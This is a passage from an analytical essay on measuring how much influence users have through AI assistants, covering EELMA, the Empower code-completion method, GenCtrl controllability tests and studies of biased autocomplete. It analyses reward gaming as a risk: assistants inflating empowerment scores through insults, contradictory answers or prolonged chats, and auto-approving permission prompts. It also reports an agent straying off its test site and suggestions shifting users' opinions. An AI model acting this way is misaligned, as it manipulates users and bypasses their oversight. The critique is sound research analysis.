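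Capacity avoids the problem because it is a maximum over ways of choosing, so the tenant who is certain to apply still has 1 bit, for the choice between applying and not applying. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising distribution as "a device for scoring the state", not a model of the person. Capacity's drawbacks are that it also counts influence that serves none of the goals a user might have, and that it depends on the results of actions she never takes.

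A designer who prefers effective empowerment must leave out of the state any information that determines the user's choice. Ellis and colleagues deliberately do this when training on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The language model that estimates how predictable the code is is given the program so far, but not the problem it is meant to solve. If the model were also given the problem, it could presumably predict more of the program, and the programmer's estimated influence would shrink even though the programmer was just as free.

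At the same time, the state has to include whatever affects the outcome independently of the user. Some of these facts also affect what the user writes. The landlord's decision, for example, affects both whether the deposit comes back and what a tenant who has heard about it will write. Including the decision in the state makes her message predictable, but if it is left out, her knowledge of the decision counts as influence over the decision.

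### Two customers with the same transcript

An invented example shows another consequence of leaving the user's goals and habits out of the state. Ana and Ben send a shop's assistant identical messages about a broken kettle. The shop can give a refund or a replacement, and the assistant is equally likely to be talking to either customer. The table gives each customer's influence over the result in bits, first when the state doesn't identify the customer and then when it does.

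| Situation | Effective empowerment, customer not identified | Effective empowerment, customer identified | Capacity, customer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can get either; each picks at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both can get either; Ana asks for a refund 90% of the time, Ben 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Both can get either; Ana always asks for a refund, Ben for a replacement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana can only get a refund, Ben only a replacement; each asks for that | 1 | 0 | 0 |

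When the state doesn't identify the customer, the score is 1 bit in every row. If both customers pick at random, the whole bit comes from variation in each customer's own choices. If Ana asks for a refund 90% of the time and Ben 10%, 0.47 bits come from that variation and 0.53 from the difference between the two people. If their preferences are fixed, the whole bit comes from that difference. If each can get only one thing, the score is still 1 bit, even though neither has any choice.

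If the state identifies the customer, differences between people no longer affect the score. But a customer with a firm preference, like the diner who always ordered the lentils, then scores zero, the same as a customer with no choice. Capacity distinguishes these two cases.

An assistant trained on effective empowerment would have poor incentives whether or not the state identifies the customer. If it doesn't, the assistant loses nothing by withdrawing the replacement from Ana and the refund from Ben, and they find out only when one of them changes their mind. If it does, the assistant can gain up to 1 bit by making Ana unsure what to ask for.

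Mixing the two customers can reasonably be defended, because an assistant that doesn't know whom it is talking to should keep both options open, and the mixed score rewards that. If the shop gave everyone a refund, the score would fall from 1 bit to zero, and Ben would be worse off. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* explicitly allows its distribution of goals to represent either uncertainty about one person or a population with different objectives. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but variety in a population doesn't give any member more freedom.

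The defence also gets weaker once the assistant has learned its users' habits, as in the diner's case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the distribution of goals as belonging to the observer who is inferring the goal, and fix it before the interaction begins. Fixing it in advance stops an assistant from changing the score by learning more or less about the user. But because the distribution belongs to the observer, two observers who know Ana equally well as a person but expect different things of her as a customer will assign different amounts of influence to the same conversation.

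### EELMA: estimating empowerment from text

After choosing a state, the designer has to estimate mutual information from texts. Song and colleagues developed a method for this called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They wanted to evaluate software agents without writing a separate test for every skill, and they hypothesized that agents with more influence over their surroundings also perform better across many tasks.

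EELMA estimates empowerment over latent states, meaning the true situation, although the agent only receives a text that describes it. Simple counting would treat each wording of a situation as a separate state, so EELMA uses a pretrained language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains a contrastive estimator, a program that is given a description of the present and learns to pick out what actually came later from a batch of later descriptions, most of which belong to other runs. One version of the program also takes the agent's action as input, and the other doesn't. If including the action makes the true later description easier to pick out, the action had influence. The average difference between the two versions' scores is the estimate of effective empowerment.

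Song and his co-authors checked the method on two games in which they could calculate empowerment by counting transitions between true positions. The games were a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves four disks between three rods. Across positions, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same ordering. The estimates were higher where an agent had more room to move and for legal moves than for illegal ones.

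The agents in these games had randomly chosen goals, which the estimator never received. If the state had included the goal, an agent that always made the same move for a given position and goal would have scored zero. Its positive score comes from the variety of goals the experimenters gave it.

In another test, a small language model rewrote the descriptions of positions in varied English. Counting then did much worse than EELMA, with a typical error of 0.302 bits on the grid and 0.438 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127. In an appendix, however, EELMA's average estimate with rewritten descriptions was close to the true value on the grid (0.155 bits against 0.134) but far too low in the Tower of Hanoi (0.025 against 0.295). An average that is 0.27 bits too low is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127, unless the two figures weight positions differently. Some of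 the rewriting was also poor, and an embedding can merge two descriptions of a position only if both still describe it. One sentence lists the four disks as "'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'".

### Results on websites and customer service

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of site. On three of them, empowerment correlated strongly (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) with discounted reward, a measure of success that gives less credit for slower solutions. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship. Over all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

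The results look different if one counts only whether the agent solved the task, as this comparison of two of the models shows.

| Site | GPT-4o: tasks solved | GPT-4o: bits | o3: tasks solved | o3: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 14.4% | 0.51 | 12.2% | 0.38 |
| Reddit | 14.2% | 0.71 | 17.1% | 0.39 |
| Shopping | 12.8% | 0.69 | 15.0% | 0.55 |
| Shop administration | 14.8% | 0.46 | 17.0% | 0.36 |

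On three of the four sites, o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o but had less empowerment. o3 generally took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward. The correlation therefore depends partly on how much speed matters.

Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment on the Reddit copy despite poor results. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test site for outside pages, mostly on the real Reddit, where its actions led to many different pages unrelated to the task.

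Something similar happened on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents use software tools. On airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their performance. On retail tasks, where all three models failed at least 93% of the time, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, each with its own error message, so these actions influenced what came next only by changing which error appeared.

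The method was more informative about individual moments. In a version of the shop-administration site that required a login, GPT-4o found the credentials and logged in 137 times in 182 attempts. The average score was 0.268 bits when it entered valid login details and −0.094 when it entered invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) Logging in gave the agent access to much more of the site, and the score rose although no one had marked the login as important.

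### What would have to change to measure a user

EELMA measures the model's own empowerment. The actions are the model's moves, clicks and tool calls, and the environment is the websites and tools. In the customer-service test, nothing measures how much the customer could influence the result.

Measuring a user's empowerment would require swapping these roles, so that the user's messages became the actions and the assistant became part of the environment. That change is easy in theory, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* already uses a similar contrastive estimator with a simulated person's actions. Representing the state is harder. In the two games, each text described the whole position, so an embedding only had to represent different wordings of the same position similarly. A transcript usually leaves out the deadline, the landlord's decision and what the tenant knows,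 and no embedding can recover that missing information.

The estimator also needs many runs that pass through similar states. Song and his co-authors could generate 800 or 1,600 runs for a game, and for WebArena they added tasks written by a language model. Nobody can return the same tenant to the same point in a conversation hundreds of times. A developer could pool conversations from different tenants, but then the score would mix differences between tenants with the freedom each one has, as it did for Ana and Ben. Simulated users would provide enough runs, but the score would reflect the simulator's behavior.

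There would also be no true value to check the estimates against, unlike in the games. This matters more if the estimate is used as a reward. Song and his co-authors suggest EELMA as a possible training objective but have not tried it, and they warn that agents might game the metric. An assistant trained to raise a user's score could learn to answer slightly different requests with replies that have very different embeddings, even if the user saw no useful difference between them.

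## The text the user writes next

The user's next words are the easiest outcome to record, and Ellis and colleagues used them to train coding assistants with Empower. They wanted to solve a familiar problem. A programmer accepts a large block of suggested code that looks right, then has to find and fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. The assistant could ask more questions first, but questions interrupt people. They wanted an assistant that writes only what the programmer would obviously have written and stops before the next real decision.

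### How Empower decides where to stop

The state is the program so far, the user's action is to accept or reject a suggestion and add a token, and the outcome is the future text of the program. Training uses only finished programs, each split at a random point. The text before the split is the state, and the text after it is what the programmer wrote next. The assistant learns to continue the first part with the beginning of the second, so the method only has to determine how much of the second part to include.

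That depends on how probable a language model considers the continuation. If the model gives some text a probability q, the text's surprise is −log2 q bits. Text that is certain has a surprise of zero, and text with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit. Empower uses the longest continuation for which

−log2 q(next i tokens | program so far) < η,

where η is a threshold that the developer picks. This is the same as requiring the whole continuation to have a probability above 2^−η. A threshold of 0.32, which the team used with simulated programmers, requires a probability of about 0.80. A threshold of 4, which they used with real people, requires only about 0.06.

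Suppose a programmer has typed `cheap = [p for` and the finished line is `cheap = [p for p in prices if p < 20]`, which collects all prices below 20. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Next token | Probability of the token | Probability of the continuation so far | Total surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| `prices` | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
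| `if` | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| `p` | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| `<` | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| `20` | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5.05 |
| `]` | 0.95 | 0.03 | 5.12 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the continuation ends after `if`. With a threshold of 4, it ends after `<`, so the assistant writes everything up to the price limit and leaves the number to the programmer. The continuation stops there because the language model couldn't predict the number, and nobody had to mark it as the important decision.

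The rule doesn't always stop at a decision, because surprise adds up across tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.97, the total passes 0.32 bits at the eighth token and 4 bits at the ninety-second, even if the programmer has nothing to decide at either point.

Ellis and colleagues apply the rule to the programs before training. The assistant learns from the results where a suggestion should end, so it does none of this arithmetic while someone is using it.

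### From effective empowerment to entropy

The rule comes from effective empowerment, which measures influence under the way a person actually behaves. Here A is the next token the programmer writes, S is the program so far and Y is the future text. The influence of A on Y cannot exceed H(A|S), the entropy of the action given the state, which Ellis and colleagues estimate by the surprisal of the token the programmer actually wrote. On this reasoning, writing a predictable stretch of code gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant might as well write it.

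Ellis and his co-authors present the entropy as an upper limit, but with this outcome it is more than that. The future text contains the token itself. Anyone who has the future text and knows where the old text ended can simply read off what the programmer wrote next, so no uncertainty about the token remains and

I(A;Y|S) = H(A|S).

Influence over the future text therefore equals the unpredictability of the next token. This holds exactly in the team's simulation, where the programmer cannot change earlier code. In a real editor, people delete text, and a deleted token may leave no trace in the finished program.

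The estimate from a single token is rougher because it uses only what one person wrote, while entropy is the average surprise over everything the person might have written. Suppose nine programmers in ten sort a list in ascending order and the tenth sorts it in descending order. The choice has 0.47 bits of entropy, but the estimate is 0.15 bits for an ascending sort and 3.32 for a descending one. At a threshold of 0.32, the training continuation can include the conventional choice and stops only before the unusual one. Most of the examples would then teach the assistant to make this decision for the programmer.

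Ellis and colleagues also set γ to zero, which removes influence at later steps from the objective. A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* links effective empowerment to reward, but only when γ is close to 1, so it doesn't support Empower.

Empower also doesn't directly maximise the programmer's influence. It only trains the assistant to copy predictable stretches of existing programs, with no extra reward for reaching a point where the next token is especially hard to predict. This makes the method safer than the objective behind it, because an assistant that learns by copying isn't rewarded for writing confusing code.

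### Tests with simulated programmers

The 4,138 training problems came from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The language model Gemma-3-27B attempted each problem once, and the team kept both right and wrong solutions. In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Ellis and colleagues say that Empower needs only examples of human-written text, but in these experiments a model wrote the examples.

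The test used 554 competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Gemma-3-27B now played the programmer. It read the problem, then for at most fifty rounds accepted or rejected a suggestion and wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The assistant, one of three smaller models, received only the code. The team compared Empower with untrained versions of the same assistants, some with a cap on suggestion length, and with versions trained to copy a fixed ten or twenty tokens. In a second set of runs, which also included assistants trained on continuations of random length, Llama-3.3-70B both wrote the training programs and played the programmer.

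The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the other assistants built on the same model.

| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Gemma as programmer: best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Llama as programmer: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
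| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons. The standard errors are one to two percentage points, so five of its leads are clear, but its lead with Qwen3-8B and Llama as the programmer could be chance. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over trained alternatives, or nearly three times as many solutions. The results with Gemma imply a little over twice as many, and only Llama-3.1-8B with the second simulated programmer shows a gain of about 192%. The ICML abstract no longer includes that figure.

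The researchers also wanted to measure effort, so they defined a discounted pass rate. An incorrect program scores zero, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

For example, a correct program that required the programmer to read 400 tokens and write 200 scores 0.87. With Gemma as the programmer, Empower averaged 0.148 to 0.156, compared with 0.057 to 0.088 for the best alternatives. Nearly all of this lead comes from the simulated programmer solving more problems, as it didn't solve each one with less effort. The average score of a solved problem, which is the discounted rate divided by the plain one, was 0.85 to 0.88 with Empower and 0.89 with untrained assistants capped at ten tokens.

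The simulation also favours cautious suggestions, because the simulated programmers cannot delete code and accepting a wrong line does them serious harm. The team doesn't report how many problems these programmers solved alone, so some of the weaker assistants may have left them worse off than having no assistant. That would make Empower's lead over those assistants less impressive.

### Tests with eighteen people

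In the user study, eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking across a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem alone, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower. The other was the same model without Empower training, with suggestions capped at twenty tokens, which people in a pilot study had liked. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

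| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the eighteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more, and seventeen said they had to delete less of its work. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.015 for the main preference matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives 0.031, so the result is still unlikely to be due to chance.

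People may have preferred Empower simply because it gave them about a third as much text to read and reject. The number of suggestions multiplied by their average length comes to about 9,100 characters per person for Empower and 27,400 for the untrained assistant. People also accepted fewer suggestions in total from Empower, about 17 compared with 21. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion, but Empower's suggestions were also much shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of what they accepted from the other assistant. It is therefore doubtful that Empower was better at guessing what people wanted, though it clearly interrupted them less.

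### Good timing as a rival explanation

Ellis and colleagues describe their results as the first demonstration that developers can train an assistant to empower its user in a real setting. But an engineer could have arrived at the same rule without the concept of empowerment, by reasoning that a completion tool should stop when it is no longer confident, and the experiments give no reason to prefer either description.

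The results do show that where a suggestion stops matters a great deal. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the versions of Llama-3.1-8B that learned to copy a fixed or random number of tokens solved 10% to 11% of the problems, compared with 17% for the untrained version and 28% for Empower. All the trained versions had learned from the same programs, so training on the programmer's style wasn't enough to improve the results.

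One would need to compare Empower with other rules that adapt to the text before crediting empowerment in particular. An assistant could stop at the end of each line, at the first token that was hard to predict, or where programmers had tended to reject what came next. Only the last rule requires feedback from users, which Empower was designed to avoid. One would also need to measure influence separately, for example by checking whether people with different intentions ended up with correspondingly different programs. The user study gave people a fixed problem with a correct answer, so they had little to decide except how to solve it.

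In their lay summary of the ICML paper, the researchers describe text that the assistant is confident every human would write. This is a slight exaggeration at the threshold of 0.32. At a threshold of 4, the language model gives some of the training continuations less than a 10% chance of being right. A programmer who knows the problem may find them more predictable than the language model, which isn't given the problem. Even so, the assistant that people in the pilot tended to prefer, with a threshold of 4, guesses well beyond the obvious.

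### Random letters, "I do" and "yes, delete it"

The unpredictability of the user's next text may predict well enough where a programmer wants to take over, but it doesn't work as a definition of influence because it can overstate or understate how much influence the user has.

If a cat walks across a keyboard and types eight random letters, the message has 37.6 bits of entropy. A person who is equally likely to accept either of two job offers makes a choice with 1 bit of entropy. If the outcome is the text itself, the cat has more influence than the person, because the letters will certainly appear in the transcript. Typing errors, unusual spellings and random changes of subject also count as influence.

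Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which the same mistake affects channel capacity. A robot can either let a person reach any of four goals or give them a board of seven switches unrelated to those goals. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of capacity and the useful option provides 3.70, so a robot that maximises capacity offers the switches. The details of how a user phrases a message are much like these switches. Counting only what the outcome reveals about the person's goal would remove this noise, so random letters would score zero.

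This correction doesn't help with messages that are both predictable and important. At a wedding, "I do" might be 99.9% certain by the time the registrar asks, so the reply has about 0.01 bits of entropy. It also reveals almost nothing about the couple's goal, which everyone already knows. But the reply changes the couple's legal position, and the registrar asks because either of them could still say no. If the outcome were whether the couple is married, channel capacity would give the choice 1 bit. Effective empowerment would still give it 0.01 bits, but at least that low value would be due to the couple's firm intention.

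A user's reply of "Yes, delete it" to a permission prompt is a more practical example. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could infer when a person's next action is predictable and take it automatically. In Claude Code, where users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, a "yes" has a surprise of less than 0.16 bits, below either threshold. An assistant that applied Empower's rule would answer these prompts itself, even though they exist for the few cases in which the user would have stopped something.

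Completing predictable code arguably takes no choice away from the programmer, because a suggestion does nothing until the programmer accepts it. This defence of the method doesn't cover an assistant that acts on its prediction. A developer could lower the threshold for actions with serious consequences, but would then need a separate estimate of how serious each action is, because the probability of a text doesn't measure that.

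### Carrying the measure over to a chat

In code completion, the programmer and the assistant write the same document. Each token in a suggestion is one the programmer would otherwise have had to type, and a finished program shows what that token was. In a chat, the assistant writes its own turn, and the logs don't show what the user would have written in its place, so Empower's training procedure has no user-written version of that turn to copy.

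A developer could still use the quantity behind it as a reward. The reward would be H(M|S), the unpredictability of the user's next message M given the transcript S up to the end of the assistant's reply. The assistant would then try out replies and learn which ones raise the reward. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The table shows invented examples of the kinds of answer the user might give, not counting differences in wording.

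| The assistant's reply | What the user might write next | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct instructions | Thanks (90%) or a follow-up question (10%) | 0.47 |
| "Is the stain still wet?" | Yes or no, equally likely | 1 |
| "Tell me more about the shirt." | Eight equally likely kinds of answer | 3 |
| Instructions that contradict themselves | Eight equally likely kinds of complaint or question | 3 |
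| "You should have been more careful." | Sixteen equally likely kinds of retort | 4 |

The complete answer scores lowest because it leaves the user with little to say. A precise question may be the most helpful way to begin, but it scores lower than a vague one. The contradictory instructions score as high as the vague question, and the insult scores highest.

Open questions can be valuable, and someone planning a career change may get more from being asked what they enjoy than from a list of jobs. The reward would encourage an assistant to ask, but only because the question makes the user's next message hard to predict. What the assistant does with the answer doesn't affect its score for that turn, so it could ask what the user enjoys and then ignore the reply.

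Message length causes a further problem when wording counts. The entropy of a message is the sum of each token's entropy given the tokens before it. If tokens add 2 bits on average, a hundred-token complaint adds 200 bits and a three-token thank-you adds 6. The assistant could therefore score higher by making people explain themselves at length. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this incentive, but the assistant could then score higher by getting people to write in fragments and unusual words.

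If the developer also restores a γ above zero so that later turns count, the objective rewards the assistant for keeping the conversation going. A user who gets a good answer and closes the window adds nothing further to the objective. At 3 bits per message and γ = 0.9, one more message from the user adds 3 bits, and five add 12.3 in total.

Counting messages that share a meaning as one action would remove differences in spelling and style, but an angry message and a puzzled one would still count as different actions. Measuring what the message reveals about the user's goal works better against insults, since a retort may contain little information about the shirt. But an assistant could exploit this measure by giving a deliberately incomplete answer, so that users with different goals had to come back and explain them. Their messages would be highly informative, even though a complete answer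 would have been better for all of these users.

No one appears to have trained a chat assistant on this reward, so these are predictions from the formula. A developer would probably combine it with other rewards, such as helpfulness ratings, which would penalise insults and contradictions. The ratings would then distinguish good replies from bad ones, and the empowerment term would add a general preference for replies that leave the user with more to say.

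### When suggestions change what people write

Outside programming, the method applies most naturally to writing assistance, which Ellis and colleagues mention as a next step, because the assistant again completes the user's own text. But effective empowerment treats the person's way of behaving as fixed, and research on writing tools shows that suggestions change it.

Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos found in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020) that people who wrote image captions with word suggestions produced shorter captions, with fewer words that the system had not predicted. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people use a language model that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society. The model affected the opinions people expressed both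 in their texts and in a survey afterwards.

Newer and larger experiments had similar results. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased completions. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's position, both in the text and in a later survey, and most didn't notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people beforehand or afterwards made no difference.

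People often leave suggested text that doesn't fit their views uncorrected, even though they can reject or edit it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in Britain each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of the three, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and the changes were mostly small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the versions on a scale where 1 means identical. The rate of editing stayed below 30% for every model and every type of input, even when the model received only a rating from 0 to 100. Some participants may have left a paragraph alone because it was accurate, but a single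 number can't convey a person's reasons, so many must have accepted reasons the model had supplied.

The interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) help explain this. Participants who wrote with an opinionated assistant felt in control because they could always change a suggestion. Some also recognised that accepting suggestions had moved their text away from their original position, and one was comfortable with that because accepting had been their own choice. Acceptance therefore doesn't show that a person would have written the same thing alone. Empower's training assumes the reverse, that people would accept whatever they would have written alone, which is more plausible but doesn't cover the other suggestions they accept.

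If suggestions make people's writing more predictable, as Arnold and his co-authors found, then H(A|S) falls, and effective empowerment correctly falls too. Yet the training rule would make the assistant's completions longer, because more of the text is predictable. Suppose programmers get used to accepting `20` as the price limit in the earlier example, and its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5. A new assistant, trained on their programs with a threshold of 4, would now write the limit as well, since the whole continuation has a probability of 0.29. It would be making a decision that the rule once left to the programmer, even though nobody had judged that decision unimportant.

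Entropy also stays the same when people change sides but the split remains equally uneven. If 70 of 100 people would argue for a proposal and 30 against it, and biased suggestions reverse these numbers, the entropy is 0.88 bits before and after, although at least 40 people have changed sides. If 90 would have argued for the proposal and suggestions push 40 of them to the other side, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. An assistant rewarded when users' writing is unpredictable could therefore increase its reward by promoting the less common view.

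Detecting such changes requires a comparison with what people write when they get no suggestions. Experiments do this with a control group, and a developer could do it by randomly withholding suggestions from some users. In the Empower study, all eighteen participants first worked without an assistant, which allows a partial comparison, but Ellis and colleagues don't report how the participants' programs changed once the assistants were switched on. A measure that used unassisted writing as its baseline would also have to separate unwanted changes from welcome ones, such as when a programmer learns a better way to filter a list from a suggestion and uses it afterwards.

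## What the user can get the assistant to write

When the outcome is the user's next message, an assistant can score well without giving a good answer. For a chat, it is more natural to treat the user's messages as the actions and the assistant's reply as the outcome. A developer can record both in full, and engineers have long studied the general problem of getting a system to produce a chosen output.

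### Dialogue as a control process

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can bring a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired condition. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, applied it to chatbots and image generators. In their model, which comes mostly from researchers at Apple, a conversation starts from an opening text x₀. At each turn the user supplies an input u, and the system produces a reply x that depends on everything so far:

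xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀).

They call the latest reply the state, although φ uses the whole history. A readout function h turns the reply into a measured value, y = h(x), such as its length in characters or a formality score. The choice of h matters as much as the choice of sensor did for the agent with the box. If h counts characters, a user who gets an answer of the requested length counts as fully in control, even if the answer is false.

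The reachable set contains every outcome that some sequence of user inputs can produce from a given opening. The system is controllable over a range of values if users can reach the whole range from every opening. A single opening where this fails would make the system uncontrollable over that range, so in the experiments a value counts as controllable if users can reach it from at least 90% of openings.

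If a model always gives the same reply to the same messages, empowerment (the channel capacity from those messages to the measured value) is log2 of the number of reachable values, just as it was log2 of the number of reachable cells in the open room. Ten reachable values give 3.32 bits.

### Estimating the reachable set

Nobody can try every possible message, so Cheng and colleagues draw messages at random from a distribution that the tester chooses and record the measured values. Formality scores run continuously from 0 to 1, and an error margin of 0.1 divides them into 10 bins. The method ignores any bin that receives less than a minimum share p of the replies. To find all the other bins with a failure chance of at most δ, the tester needs at least m samples, where

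m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and N is the number of bins. (The number of samples must also be at least N.) With 10 bins, a 5% failure chance and a 5% minimum share, this gives 104 samples. A single sample misses a bin that receives 5% of the replies with a probability of 0.95, so all 104 miss it with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁴, or 0.0048. There are at most ten such bins, which puts the chance of missing any of them at 0.048 or less.

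The bound holds for any model, and the tester doesn't need to know how the model works, but it can require more samples than necessary. When the team checked it on formality with Gemma3-4B, about 40 samples were enough.

However, a kind of reply that only one message in a thousand produces falls below the minimum share, so it doesn't count as reachable. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% would include it, but the same formula would then require 5,296 samples. The shares also depend on which messages the tester draws, and the team warns that its guarantees don't carry over to messages drawn differently. The method therefore estimates what users can obtain if they write messages like those the tester's templates produce.

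### How often control failed

The main experiments used three small language models with three or four billion parameters. Each conversation began with an unrelated opening line, followed by a request, such as one for a story with a given level of formality. If the reply missed the target, the next message asked the model to try again and gave the requested value and, for most tasks, the measured one. This continued for up to five turns. The table shows how much of the requested range was controllable in a version where the first request also included five worked examples.

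| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Under 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An even or an odd number | Under 100% | 100% | Under 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Users had full control in three of the twelve cases. Without the worked examples, they could not fully control formality with any of the three models, all of which tended to produce formal text.

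In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for a story that was 25.65% formal and wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After feedback that this was too informal, it wrote about being fed up with the rain and scored 25.24%. It did worse when asked for 96.31%. It settled on "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", changed "at once" to "immediately" and then to "without delay", and finally returned to its earlier sentence. All these versions scored above 99%.

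These failure rates probably overstate the difficulty of ordinary requests, because real users don't ask for 25.65% formality and commercial assistants run on much larger models. Larger versions of Qwen did better on the same tasks, but a 14-billion-parameter version given no worked examples still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

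The experiments also show that a model can be able to produce a value without producing it on request. In a test with image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The paper's appendix calls these models theoretically controllable, while its main text says that saturation is not controllable. Channel capacity is consistent with the appendix. If each request always gives the same image, the capacity is the full 3.32 bits, although the user could use this influence only with a list of which request produces which saturation.

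SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed after too many of the unrelated openings to meet the 90% requirement. Its average performance was therefore good, but someone who needs a guarantee would not rate it well.

### Inputs that no one would think of

The idea of a reachable set for language models dates from 2023, when Stefano Soatto and colleagues analysed it in *Taming AI Bots*. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes that analysis as limited to "meaningful sentences" and instead allows any string as an input.

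*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* tested whether placing an input of at most ten tokens before a short Wikipedia passage could make a model continue with a particular token. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the actual next token was reachable more than 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model were reachable at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, the figure for Falcon-7b was 46%. Inputs of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

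These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable input exists. They also cover only a single token rather than a whole reply, on models from 2023. But they show that short inputs can produce a surprisingly large set of outputs.

Software found these inputs, and an input can work without meaning anything to a reader. The reachable set can therefore include replies that no user will ever get, because no one would think of the messages that produce them. Such messages are available to users but unknown to them, like the dispute service that the tenant had never heard of. *GenCtrl* only partly avoids this problem. Its messages are readable, but the tester writes the templates, and ordinary users may phrase their requests quite differently.

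An even simpler way to reach many outputs in a chat is to ask the assistant to repeat some text. If it always complies, the user can obtain any reply she can type, so the capacity for replies of a hundred tokens is up to 1,561 bits. A program that copied every message back would have the same capacity.

### What people manage to obtain

Measuring how much of a model's range people can access requires watching them try. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) did this for image generators and language models in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They call an output producible if the model can generate it. "Reachable" in their title means that people manage to obtain the output, which is a stricter condition than being in control theory's reachable set.

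They split a user's disappointment into two parts:

best possible value − value obtained = producibility gap + steerability gap.

The producibility gap is the difference in value between the best output imaginable and the best one the model can generate. The steerability gap is the difference in value between the best output the model can generate and the one the user gets. Suppose the ideal logo would be worth 10 to a shop owner, the best logo the model can generate is worth 9, and the one she gets is worth 4. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 5. Steerability is how well real people can get a model to produce the output they want when the model is capable of producing it.

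Measuring steerability usually requires knowing what a person wants. Vafa and colleagues avoided this by giving people a goal. They showed a participant an image generated by a model and asked them to reproduce it with the same model in five attempts. The model had already produced the image, so any failure was a failure of steering. The study covered ten image models, 277 participants and 554 goal images, and separate raters compared the results.

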